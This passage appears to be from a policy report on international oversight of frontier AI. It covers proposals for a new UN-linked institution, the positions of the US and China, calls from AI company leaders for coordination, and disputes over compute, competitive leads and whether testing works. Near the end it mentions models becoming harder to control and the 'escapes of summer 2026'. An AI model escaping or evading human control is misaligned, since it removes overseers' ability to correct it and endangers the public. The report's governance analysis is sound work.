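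The text that the President of Finland published is less definite. It calls on UN members to build on existing mechanisms as well as explore a new institution, so a supporter of a regime complex could sign it too. Türkiye has proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and Britain a set of global principles.

Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call, including its idea of a new institution. He has not said exactly which powers such an institution should have.

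The United States has shown no support for an international inspector. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He also wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not endorse an inspector. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, mainly to coordinate rules and spread the technology.

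Several company leaders have asked for more international coordination on AI than their governments have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a global standards body over the summer. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, published by Common Dreams, describes a September essay in which he called for a worldwide slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants Washington to lead on shared standards. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. These are requests to governments, and the companies have kept releasing more capable models.

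The next opportunity may be Britain's G20 presidency. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain could use it to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both are in the G20, which makes it a more promising place to start than the call that neither has signed.

### The facts in dispute

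People who favour different designs often want the same things but make different predictions, such as whether the strongest AI will keep needing huge data centres. An inspection agency, a joint developer and a treaty triggered by computing power all depend on that need continuing. If small or scattered groups of chips become enough, a body that sets standards for testing and security would lose less of its effectiveness, because it does not have to find every developer.

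Estimates of the leaders' advantage also differ. Trump puts the American lead over China at a year or more. Emery‑Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rivals often matched a new achievement within months, but that this might change if advanced AI helped its owners make further discoveries. A widening lead would help a joint developer stay ahead of outsiders, but it would also give the leading state less reason to share. If rivals keep catching up, each has more to gain from a mutual limit.

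The choice of institution also depends on whether AI becomes safer as it improves. If developers find a reliable way to make their systems follow instructions, they may have little reason to take further risks, and a small club of responsible owners could be enough. If each generation of models is both more useful and harder to control, the owners themselves are the danger, and only limits that bind them would help.

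Finally, people disagree about whether tests can reveal a danger before it does harm. A conditional treaty would depend on such tests, as would any body that certified models as safe. Researchers could gather evidence on this without waiting for a treaty by recording what developers' tests predicted before each release and comparing it with the incidents that followed, starting with the escapes of summer 2026.
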